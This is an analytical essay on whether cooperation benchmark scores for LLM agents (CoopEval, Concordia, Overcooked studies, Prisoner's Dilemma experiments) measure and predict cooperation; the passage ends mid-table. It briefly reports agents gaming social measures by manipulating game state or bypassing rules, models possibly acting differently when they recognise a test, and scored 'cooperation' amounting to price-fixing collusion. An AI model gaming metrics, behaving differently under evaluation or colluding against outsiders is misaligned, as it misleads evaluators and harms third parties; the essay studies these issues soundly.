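Tešić and colleagues fitted the layouts to 80 per cent of the blocks and used them to predict scores on the held-out 20 per cent. For most entries, the predictions were better than guessing the entry's average score. Two machine-learning methods that can capture interactions between demands did slightly better than the layouts. For several entries, no method predicted well, which suggests that the labels miss much of what determined the scores. The researchers interpreted an entry's profile only if its layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in the held-out scores. This test is still fairly easy, because the held-out blocks appear to come from the same scenarios as the others.

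Higher-scoring entries were not consistently more cooperative. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure, and some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. The table compares an entry from Team 1, one of the higher-scoring teams, with Team 10's entry. Team 10's entry was probably one of the eight weaker ones, because its margins of error are about twice as wide as Team 1's, which is consistent with having a quarter of the data.

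| Estimate | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Forgiveness | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Convention following | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Time pressure | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Base chance | 0.82 | 0.76 |

These estimates come from a list of all entries, including those whose layouts predicted poorly, so the comparison is only an illustration.

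Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances (ρ). The differences in the table are small, but they grow when the formula multiplies the chances together. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the predicted score is ρ⁷, which is about 0.26 for Team 1 and 0.15 for Team 10. The contest's organisers also reported that the winner used hand-written behaviour tailored to each environment. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability, and so exploited a weakness in the contest.

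I don't think the base chances show this. Many of the demands were rare, so the base chance enters most predictions several times, and almost any general improvement in an entry's scores will raise the base chance. A scenario with none of the seven demands may also require cooperation, since the analysis had dropped nine of the original 16 labels.

The "visitor" estimate raises a further doubt. Team 1's ability there is higher than its base chance, so the layout predicts a score about 19 per cent higher when the demand is present. It is hard to see what kind of demand would raise a score. The profiles are good evidence that a contest score reflects other things as well as cooperation, but they are weak evidence that the winners were uncooperative.

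### Tags chosen before the contest

Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, so they could not use the lower scores as evidence that the demands were real. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in the Concordia Contest by tagging each environment, before anyone had submitted an agent, with the capabilities they thought it would require.

| Environment | Tags |
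|---|---|
| Reality show | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Choosing a pub | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling over fruit | negotiation, calculation |
| Deciding whether to strike | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Forming an alliance | negotiation, persuasion |

A statistical model estimated how each tag affected scores. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues say this is what we would expect if the benchmark tests the capabilities it targets.

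The finding is encouraging, but we would also expect it if the tagged scenarios were harder for other reasons. The tags largely coincide with the environments. Only the pub scenarios have the coordination tag, and they also have hidden information and many friends to keep track of. The persuasion tag applies everywhere except in haggling, so it is hard to tell whether persuasion lowers scores or haggling is just easier.

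Suppose every scenario in an environment had the tags listed above. Even if we knew the exact average score in each of the five environments, we would have only five numbers from which to work out the effects of eight tags. Many different sets of effects would fit those numbers equally well, and the choice between them would depend on the model's starting assumptions.

A tagged scenario might also be hard for several other reasons. Smith and colleagues normalised scores against each scenario's theoretical maximum, which may be easier to approach in some scenarios than in others. They also often attribute failures, such as agents getting distracted from the task, to the small language model that all the agents shared. A long scenario with many characters would probably expose these weaknesses even if it required no cooperation.

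Choosing tags in advance prevents researchers from fitting the labels to the results, but it can't separate a tag's effect from the effects of other features that the tagged scenarios share. To separate them, an evaluator could write pairs of scenarios that differ in a single demand. In one version of the pub game, for example, the friends could already agree on where to go, and in the other the agent would have to persuade them. The number of characters, the length of the conversation and the available points would stay the same. If scores fell only in the second version, it would be much more reasonable to attribute the drop to the need for persuasion.

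Even then, the drop would be evidence about persuasion, which is not the same as cooperation. Smith and colleagues found that persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from their "rational agent" baseline. A persuasive agent can help friends agree on a pub that suits them all, but it can also talk them into its own favourite.

### Reward and reliance on a partner

Teams often receive a shared reward for completing a task, and researchers commonly treat a high reward as a sign of good cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks collect onions, put them into pots and serve the soup. The study measured how much each cook's actions relied on the other's.

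Their measure describes every action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts that it makes true or false. Two actions are interdependent if one cook's action makes true something that the other cook's later action needs. For instance, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which allows the other to pick it up. The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

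- The object ends up contributing to the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup that the team serves.
- The object does not go round in a loop. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

In this game, a constructive interdependence is in effect a useful handover. The researchers counted these in two kitchens. In one, the layout separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone. In the other, handovers are optional because one cook can do everything while the other stands idle, though passing onions across the counter is more efficient than carrying them around.

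Biswas and colleagues tested four agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) that earlier researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar partners. They recruited 36 people as partners, five of them for a pilot study. The averages were as follows.

| Agent | Optional: reward | Optional: useful handovers | Required: reward | Required: useful handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
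| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

The correlation between reward and useful handovers was 0.81 in the kitchen where cooperation was required, but only 0.19 in the kitchen where it was optional. In the optional kitchen, differences in handovers therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in reward. For example, MEP's teams received more than twice as much reward there as FCP's but made slightly fewer useful handovers.

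The strong correlation in the other kitchen is less informative than it looks. All four agents' teams made almost exactly one useful handover for every five points of reward. We would expect this if the layout forces the cooks to pass the same ingredients across for every soup, since neither measure could then rise without the other.

Agents can earn similar rewards while working in very different ways. When each agent played with a copy of itself in the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, but COLE's pairs made 10.23 useful handovers and HSP's made 1.82.

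The agents also missed many chances to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues paired them with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. COLE's teams averaged 0.60 useful handovers, compared with 4.43 when both cooks followed the cooperative plan, and COLE ignored 89 per cent of the scripted cook's attempts to cooperate. HSP and FCP ignored all of them, and their teams scored nothing. With human partners in the optional kitchen, the four agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of their partners' attempts.

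However, the human cooks' "attempts" may not all have been attempts to cooperate. The measure counts any onion placed on the counter as an invitation, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. The scripted cook provides better evidence because its plan depended on its partner.

A low handover count does not always mean poor cooperation either. Two cooks who agree to run separate pots and stay out of each other's way have coordinated well but would score zero. Biswas and colleagues deliberately limited their measure to cases in which one partner's action enables the other's, and they plan to broaden it. For now, the measure shows that reward can be high without much mutual reliance, but whether more reliance would have been better depends on the kitchen.

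This matters if developers use the measure as a goal. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with a bonus for useful handovers. Handovers rose steadily, while the task reward stayed about the same. The researchers see this as progress because the agents learned to cooperate without earning less task reward. But the extra handovers didn't produce noticeably more soup either. They might still be worthwhile if they made the agents better partners for people who want to work that way, but the experiment didn't test this.

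Agents can also exploit how a measure is defined. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a study by Gallego in which language models designed strategies for social dilemmas. The models produced much more cooperative behaviour when given four social measures as feedback instead of a single reward. However, Gallego also identified two kinds of attack, manipulating the game's state and bypassing its rules, that exploited the measures' definitions without improving anyone's welfare.

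### A model that was too generous

An agent's own payoff can be even more misleading than a shared reward, because it may fall when the agent is generous. For example, Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5's occasional generosity with contracts in CoopEval as "overly nice". They don't say which contracts they meant, but the most likely ones are those in the Public Goods Game, where each player gets 1 point if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate.

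With contracts, the six models averaged 1.44 points in that game, close to the maximum. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1.04 it earned without contracts and less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. The margin of error is wide (±0.62 points), so a few contracts that lost Claude many points may explain the result.

In an invented example, three players all contribute to the pool and get 1.5 points each, but one of them has signed a contract to give each partner 0.4 points for contributing. That player ends up with 0.7 points and the others with 1.9. On CoopEval's normalised scale, that player scores −0.6 and each partner scores 1.8, although all three contributed equally and the contract offer may have persuaded the others to do so.

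One game of this kind can decide a ranking. The table gives normalised scores with contracts, calculated from the published payoffs.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Trust Game | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Public Goods Game | −0.31 | 1.55 |
| **Average** | **0.56** | **0.78** |

Claude scored higher than Qwen in three of the four games, but Qwen's average is higher because of the Public Goods Game. Qwen was also one of the models that occasionally defected, so ranking the two models by average score would put the less cooperative one first, at least if cooperativeness means willingness to help.

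Tewolde and colleagues could reply that CoopEval was not meant to measure kindness. They call their approach "morality-agnostic" and ask whether agents can find and sustain arrangements that benefit a selfish player. On this view, paying partners more than necessary is a mistake, and Claude's score rightly reflects that.

I find this reply convincing. It also fits the models' written reasoning, which justified most decisions at least partly by the agent's own payoff, according to a language model used as a judge. In the Public Goods Game, the share was about 90 per cent. CoopEval's scores are reasonable evidence of success at rational cooperation among these six models.

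The instruction to maximise points also limits what the scores can show about a model's character. A model that defects in a single-round game may just be following that instruction. To test for goodwill, an evaluator would need to repeat the games with other instructions, such as to act for a user who cares about everyone involved, or with no stated goal. If the model's behaviour changed to match each instruction, the scores would mainly measure obedience.

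### Cooperation at someone else's expense

All the scores described so far measure benefits to the agents in the game, and sometimes only to some of them. But agents can also cooperate against people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when agents disregard the interests of others, and give collusion as an example.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, one of its games, the benchmark gives a full score for cooperation when both sellers name the highest price, 5 dollars, even though this is price-fixing from the customers' point of view.

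The sellers' average payoff also shows how much customers would pay. The 2-dollar bonus and penalty for naming different prices cancel out, so the average payoff always equals the lower price. Customers would pay that price to either seller, because in the story behind the game the seller with the higher price has to match the lower one. The average payoff was 2.19 dollars without any mechanism and 4.13 dollars with contracts, so contracts raised the price by almost 90 per cent. After the share of lower-earning models had shrunk, the average payoff reached the maximum of 5 dollars.

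None of this shows that the models were willing to exploit customers, since their instructions mentioned only numbers and points, not sellers, prices or buyers. The score also does not distinguish successful cooperation from illegal collusion, and the agreements that the benchmark would count as cooperation would be collusion in many real markets.

Including the customers in the calculation can remove the benefit entirely. Suppose each seller has one customer who values the product at 6 dollars.

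| Price | Sellers' total | Customers' total gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| $5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

CoopEval's score rises from 0 to 1, but customers pay the extra 6 dollars. If the higher price also made some customers stop buying, total welfare would fall.

Cooperation against outsiders is not always bad. In one of Concordia's environments, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. Smith and colleagues count joining the strike as cooperative and describe the higher wages as "benefiting all", which must mean all the workers, since the boss has to pay. The strike is structurally similar to the pricing game because in both, a group of sellers agrees to hold out for more money from a buyer. Many people would approve of the strike and condemn the price-fixing for reasons of bargaining power, fairness and the law, none of which appear in a payoff table.

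The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same ambiguity. In the story that gave the game its name, police question two suspects separately, and "cooperating" means not confessing. Whether we should want the suspects to cooperate depends on what they did and to whom. An evaluator therefore has to state whose benefit a score counts and, if the agents' agreement affects anyone else, report that effect with the score.

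## Whether a score predicts behaviour elsewhere

Most people who read a cooperation score want to predict how a model will behave in other situations. A company choosing between two models cares less about how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma than about how they will treat other agents when they negotiate or share a budget. The other situation may be the same game in different words, a different game, the same game with different co-players, or a deployment task that nobody designed as a game. A score can predict behaviour well in one of these cases and badly in another, so its predictive value has to be tested separately for each.

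### The same game in different words

In game theory, two descriptions of the same players, moves and payoffs describe the same game. If a score reflects a stable disposition, rewording the instructions shouldn't change the score much. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's. Their instructions described each agent as strategic and intent on maximising its payoff, in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, and they ran each version 30 times.

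When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

The most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models were 70 points apart. Affonso randomised the letters that stood for the moves, but did not run the planned tests with cover stories, goals and personalities at scale. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap would remain if the wording changed.

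The effect of the format also depended on the co-player. Against a co-player that always cooperates, an agent in this game earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose, the largest difference possible, so it must have defected in virtually every round with the table and cooperated in virtually every round with the prose. With the list it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, which implies that it cooperated about 73 per cent of the time. But when it played a copy of itself with the list, it can't have cooperated more than 24 per cent of the time, because its cooperation rate was 76 percentage points higher with the prose.

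Wording can also reverse a ranking. If a new wording changes one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and barely changes another's, their order reverses when the second model's rate lies between the first model's old and new rates.

Other changes had smaller or less certain effects. Ye and colleagues found that moral language in the rules raised cooperation, while changing how they presented the history of play usually shifted it by less than 10 points. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 points across three models and four games. That estimate is based on reconstructed published rates and was reduced by 30 per cent as a precaution, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, cooperation in a public goods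 game often fell faster and ended lower when the instructions were in Vietnamese rather than English.

Some rewording, such as adding an instruction to be selfish, gives the agent a different goal, so its behaviour ought to change. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, gave three models, all now old, selfish or unselfish personas in trust games. The personas mattered more than the model or the version of the game. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a company that writes its own instructions can't assume that a published score still applies.

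Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish results that change with the situation, which may still hold within a narrower scope, from results that change with the formatting, which reflect how someone built the experiment. They argue that researchers should claim no more than checks for such changes support. In response to the objection that these checks are too demanding, they ask less of exploratory studies than of studies meant to guide policy. An easy check for a cooperation score would be to choose several wordings in advance and publish the rate for each.

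### Different games

A model's cooperation rate predicts its behaviour in some other games but not all. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated more also tended to score higher on an index of trust, which ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. But when models bargained with one another, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, whatever their cooperation rates. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressive negotiation are separate traits. The narrow range of demands also supports the more modest conclusion that there was little variation in bargaining for any score to predict.

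A small addition to the rules can substantially change how agents play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models played four repeated games under six framings. On average, they switched moves between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without conversation and 18.9 per cent of the time when they could first send a one-sentence message. The switching rate measures how stable their play was rather than how cooperative, but the result suggests that scores from games without conversation are poor predictors of how agents behave when they can talk.

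Test length also matters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' beliefs about a game became less coherent over long interactions, and warns that short tests can miss failures that appear late.

### What an agent knows about its partner

The most detailed recent evidence on how partners affect cooperation comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers told nine models that a co-player's decision-making was X per cent similar to their own, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and sampled every decision ten times. The main game was a single round of the small Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier.

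| Model | Cooperation with no mention of similarity | At 80% similarity | At 100% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | about 0% | about 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | about 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level of similarity. The other eight would have had nearly identical scores in an ordinary single-round test, but with a fully similar partner, six always cooperated and two never did. The ordinary score would not have predicted which models would cooperate. Ten samples is a small number (an agent that cooperates a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of defecting ten times in a row), but the patterns held across many levels of similarity.

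Some of this behaviour follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an agent treats a similarity of *s* as the probability that its co-player will make the same choice, and expects the co-player to defect otherwise. Then

expected payoff from cooperating = 2 × *s* + 0 × (1 − *s*) = 2*s*

expected payoff from defecting = 1

so cooperating pays when *s* is above one half. This reasoning is controversial among philosophers, because the agent's choice is evidence about the co-player's choice but doesn't cause it. Several models nevertheless wrote out versions of the calculation.

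Kundu and colleagues then changed the payoffs. Multiplying all of them by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at one half, and doing so did not qualitatively change the models' behaviour. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever its co-player cooperates raises the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5 and lowers the threshold to one fifth. With this bonus or a larger one, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. The models' behaviour under new payoffs was thus successfully forecast from a theory of how they reason, not from their earlier cooperation rates.

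The researchers also replaced "90 per cent similar" with the equivalent "10 per cent different", and reworded the other percentages in the same way. Gemini's behaviour hardly changed, but Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude defected throughout.

How well scores predicted behaviour in other games also varied by model. In a three-player public goods game, Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60 per cent or more, DeepSeek's and Gemma's cooperation rates never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

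The source of the similarity score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

In a further experiment, the researchers calculated similarity from models' answers to existing benchmarks and had five of the models play with those scores. The average payoff was 1.016 points when the score reflected agreement on a test of expert knowledge and 1.728 when it reflected agreement on moral dilemmas. On CoopEval's normalised scale, the same five models would score 0.02 or 0.73, depending on which benchmark was used.

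### Different co-players

Changing the co-player also affects how agents behave, as Tewolde and colleagues found when agents met a new one each round. Predicting an agent's behaviour with new co-players requires knowing how it responds to others, which an overall cooperation rate doesn't show.

Affonso's figures for how often Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after cooperation (92.8 per cent) and after defection (4.5 per cent) allow a forecast of this sort. Suppose that only the co-player's last move matters. If two copies of the model play each other and each cooperates with probability *x* in one round, the probability in the next round is

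0.928*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*)

If both copies begin by cooperating, the formula gives 93 per cent in round two, 59 per cent in round ten and an average of 76 per cent. This forecast is untested, because Claude did not play a copy of itself in that study. The two rates also combine results from several games. The forecast is still useful because it is specific enough for a test to show that it is wrong.

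### Familiar games and recognisable tests

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in thousands of textbooks and articles, and language models have probably been trained on many of them. A model might defect because its training data described defection as the dominant move, or cooperate because the data described tit-for-tat winning a famous tournament. Neither response is strong evidence of how the model would act in a situation for which it has memorised no answer. Because memorisation could raise or lower a score, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

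Hiding the name of the game helps only a little, because models can still recognise the game from its payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* withheld the name and the prison story, and Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the moves were called A0 and A1, but Kimi K2.6 still referred to an "uncorrelated Prisoner's Dilemma" in its reasoning. Gemini used the textbook symbols *T*, *R* and *P* to work out when to cooperate.

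*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) checks whether models can identify a coordination game and predict that the players will converge. If they can, convergence that seems to emerge from a group of models may reproduce a result they have already read about.

A model can also recognise that a game is a test and that its moves will not help or harm anyone, even if the game is new to it. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score describes only its behaviour under test.

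An evaluator can look for both effects by using unusual payoffs, placing the same choice inside an ordinary task, and comparing runs in which the model mentions a known game or a test with runs in which it doesn't. The last comparison is only suggestive, since a model may recognise a game without mentioning it.

### The case against another Prisoner's Dilemma

Some researchers conclude that the field should move on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help, and gives four reasons:

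- The games are too simple to tell us about complex situations. More complex games don't solve the problem, because they make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Models react to framing that has nothing to do with the structure of the game, and they know the classic games from their training data.
- Models are not very strategic or goal-directed, so a move that looks cooperative may be a mistake. Such mistakes could be falsely reassuring.
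- Models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and artificial games are easy to recognise.

The third reason is the most dated, because it rests on research from 2024 and the recent models in CoopEval mostly did pursue their own payoffs. It may still apply to long interactions, where models' beliefs can become incoherent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. It lists 27 in five groups: motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, social norms, and strategy. Examples include altruism, spite, keeping commitments at a cost, and being hard to exploit. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how much of it an agent has. Piatti and colleagues studied effects of this kind when they showed that prompting agents to ask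 "what if everybody does that?" made their use of shared resources more sustainable.

Researchers who measure one property at a time can use many different tasks and keep each one fairly simple. Some of those tasks may also be harder to recognise as tests. The list includes some properties that aren't desirable, such as the ability to deceive or coerce, because they also help to predict what happens between agents.

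Defenders of simple games can reply that simplicity makes it easier to isolate causes. Kundu and colleagues changed one number in the instructions and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to that number. They could then alter the payoffs and check whether the threshold moved in the predicted direction. They could not have done this in a simulated town where many other things differed between runs. Simple games can also measure some of the properties on the Foundation's own list, such as whether an agent responds consistently when the same game is described in different words.

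The two positions are closer than they seem. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that simple games are easier to analyse and that simulated dilemmas can be useful for checking predictions about agents whose properties are known. Its argument is strongest against ranking models by their cooperation rate in one familiar game and treating the ranking as a forecast of behaviour in deployment. But scores for properties such as altruism also need validation, because they too would have to predict behaviour outside the tests that produced them.

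### Evidence from people

Psychologists and economists have asked the same question about human players. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and their choices correlated with what they reported about themselves and with their willingness to do real work to help others. The correlations were just as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. But cooperation did not predict whether people would punish those who broke social norms.

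Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found less encouraging results in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019). They compared participants' choices in several games with their own behaviour in field situations and their reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained neither well. The two studies are compatible, because people may behave consistently across similar games and still act differently when someone asks for help outside the laboratory.

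Neither result necessarily transfers to AI agents. A person's character stays much the same from game to game, whereas a developer can give a model a new persona with one sentence. Successive versions of a model can also differ more than we would expect a person to change in four months. According to Affonso, cooperation in Google's Gemini Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in version 3. But a model may be more consistent than any human if neither it nor its instructions change.

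Laboratory games predict people's behaviour in the field poorly, but this might not be true of language models. For a person, typing a choice into a computer is very different from meeting a stranger who needs help, whereas a language model may receive both the game and the real task as text. This similarity could make the prediction better, or worse if the model distinguishes the test from the real task.

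There is also direct evidence that people and models play differently. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used an AI system to search for computer programs that best reproduced how each kind of player behaved. The program fitted to people predicted models' moves less well than programs fitted to those models did, and the models' programs were likewise worse at predicting people's moves. But the programs fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as those of the model they were fitted to.

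*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tests models on three cooperation games and three punishment games from a human study. An evaluator could use data like these to check whether cooperation and punishment are as separate in models as they were in people.

### How to validate a score

Evidence that links game scores to deployment is scarce. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, discussed earlier for its public goods game, is one attempt to connect games with teamwork on scientific tasks. A convincing study of this kind could proceed as follows:

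1. Fix the score. Choose the games, wordings, co-players and formula before collecting any results from outside the test.
2. Choose an outside behaviour that matters and that one can count. In the MAMUBench scenarios, for example, this could be how often an agent stops another user's job without permission.
3. Write down the forecast, including its direction and rough size, and publish it before running the second test.
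4. Measure a simple alternative predictor, such as each model's success when it does similar tasks alone.
5. Check whether the cooperation score improves on the forecast from that alternative, preferably for models that played no part in designing the score.

The fourth and fifth steps matter because capable models may do better at almost everything. In an invented example, a cooperation score has a correlation of 0.6 with an outside behaviour, which looks impressive. But capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the behaviour and 0.7 with the score. The correlation that remains between score and behaviour after allowing for capability is

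(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.09

so the score adds almost nothing to the simpler measure.

Affonso argues that capability benchmarks cannot reveal cooperative tendencies, and reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning capability or generation. Within some families, though, larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. Directly comparing cooperation rates with benchmark scores would be a better test of whether benchmarks predict cooperation than either of these findings.

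The number of models limits what any such study can show. A rank correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two positions. With six models, there are 720 possible orders. If the rankings are unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction arises by chance 3.3 per cent of the time. The next lower value, 0.83, arises 5.8 per cent of the time and misses the usual 5 per cent limit. The rankings may therefore differ by at most two swaps between neighbours, with no model involved in both.

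With five models, a rank correlation between a cooperation score and behaviour elsewhere is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed, while with 25 models a correlation of about 0.40 is enough. A benchmark with six models, such as CoopEval, could easily miss a real but moderate correlation, and would be even less likely to show that a cooperation score predicts behaviour better than capability does. Running each model more times makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

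Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. All four of Anthropic's frontier models in Affonso's study cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. If they also behave alike in deployment, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four on whether the score predicts behaviour there.

Another option is to forecast individual decisions. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) frames the task as predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do next, based on a few of its earlier games. This gives many forecasts to check for each agent. The approach suits someone who is about to deal with a particular agent, but many forecasts about a few agents still provide little evidence about agents in general.

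### Using forecasts to test the scale

A validation study can also test whether differences between scores predict differences in behaviour. In the invented example below, four models have equally spaced cooperation scores, and researchers count how many commitments each model keeps in two tasks.

| Model | Cooperation score | Commitments kept, scheduling | Commitments kept, purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
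| A | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 40 | 60% | 51% |
| C | 60 | 70% | 58% |
| D | 80 | 80% | 90% |

The score ranks the models correctly in both tasks. In scheduling, each 20-point increase in score corresponds to an increase of 10 percentage points in kept commitments, which supports treating the score as an interval scale for this behaviour. In purchasing, the same 20-point increase corresponds to an increase of 1, 7 or 32 percentage points, so only the order of the scores is informative.

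Even the scheduling results don't support comparing scores as ratios. Model D scores twice as high as B but keeps only a third more commitments. The straight line through the four results puts commitments kept at 40 per cent when the score is zero. Twice the score would mean twice the behaviour only if the line passed through zero on both measures.

The outside behaviour must be measured on a scale where the size of a difference is meaningful. A count of kept commitments meets this requirement, but a judge's marks may not. Four models are also too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve when results vary by chance.

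DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma's response to the similarity signals was far from linear. Almost all of their change from defection to cooperation came within a narrow range of reported similarity, so a ten-point difference could have a large effect or none. Forecasting their moves in that game mainly requires knowing whether the reported similarity is above the threshold.

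## How to state a comparison between scores

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper about testing search engines, cites an argument by Adams and colleagues that whether a statistical operation is appropriate depends on the statement someone uses it to make. An evaluator should therefore decide what to claim about the scores before choosing a calculation.

### Checking a claim

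1. Write the claim as an equation or an inequality.
2. Name the property it is about, such as the frequency of cooperative moves, payoff or disposition.
3. List the admissible transformations of the numbers, given that property.
4. Apply them to both sides.
5. Keep whatever is still true, and reword or drop the rest.

A claim may involve several scales, such as payoffs from different games. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, require such a claim to still hold when each scale changes independently of the others.

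CoopEval's normalised scores of 0.801 with contracts and 0.072 without a mechanism don't support the claim that "contracts produce eleven times the cooperation". The scores measure payoff rather than cooperation, and the ratio between them depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. If *C* and *N* are the average payoffs in the two conditions, the claim is *C* = 11*N*. Replacing every payoff *x* with *ax* + *b* turns this into *aC* + *b* = 11(*aN* + *b*). If the original equation was true, the new one is true only when *b* is zero.

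As an earlier section showed, each payoff's position between the two baselines stays the same when the payoff scale changes. The claim can therefore be stated as "contracts captured 80 per cent of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation, compared with 7 per cent without a mechanism".

The new wording also describes the separate games better. The figures below are calculated from the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues published for each game.

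| Game | Share of gap, no mechanism | Share of gap, contracts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10% | 84% | 8.7 | 75 points |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6% | 71% | 11.5 | 65 points |
| Trust Game | 9% | 78% | 8.4 | 69 points |
| Public Goods Game | 3% | 88% | 25.8 | 84 points |

The ratio is three times as large in the Public Goods Game as in the Trust Game, mainly because the models gained almost nothing in the Public Goods Game without a mechanism. The differences vary much less across games, and the ratios of the raw payoffs range only from 1.4 to 1.9.

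A claim that passes the check may still be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times what they did a year ago. This claim is meaningful because it is false in any unit. Affonso's claim that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini is also meaningful and false.

### Which claims suit which scores

The table applies the procedure to five common claims. "Relative" means meaningful relative to a stated baseline. The entries apply when the agents faced the same games and co-players and share baselines, and when the Elo or Rasch model fits the results.

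| Claim | Cooperation rate | Payoff in points | Normalised payoff | Elo rating or Rasch ability | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
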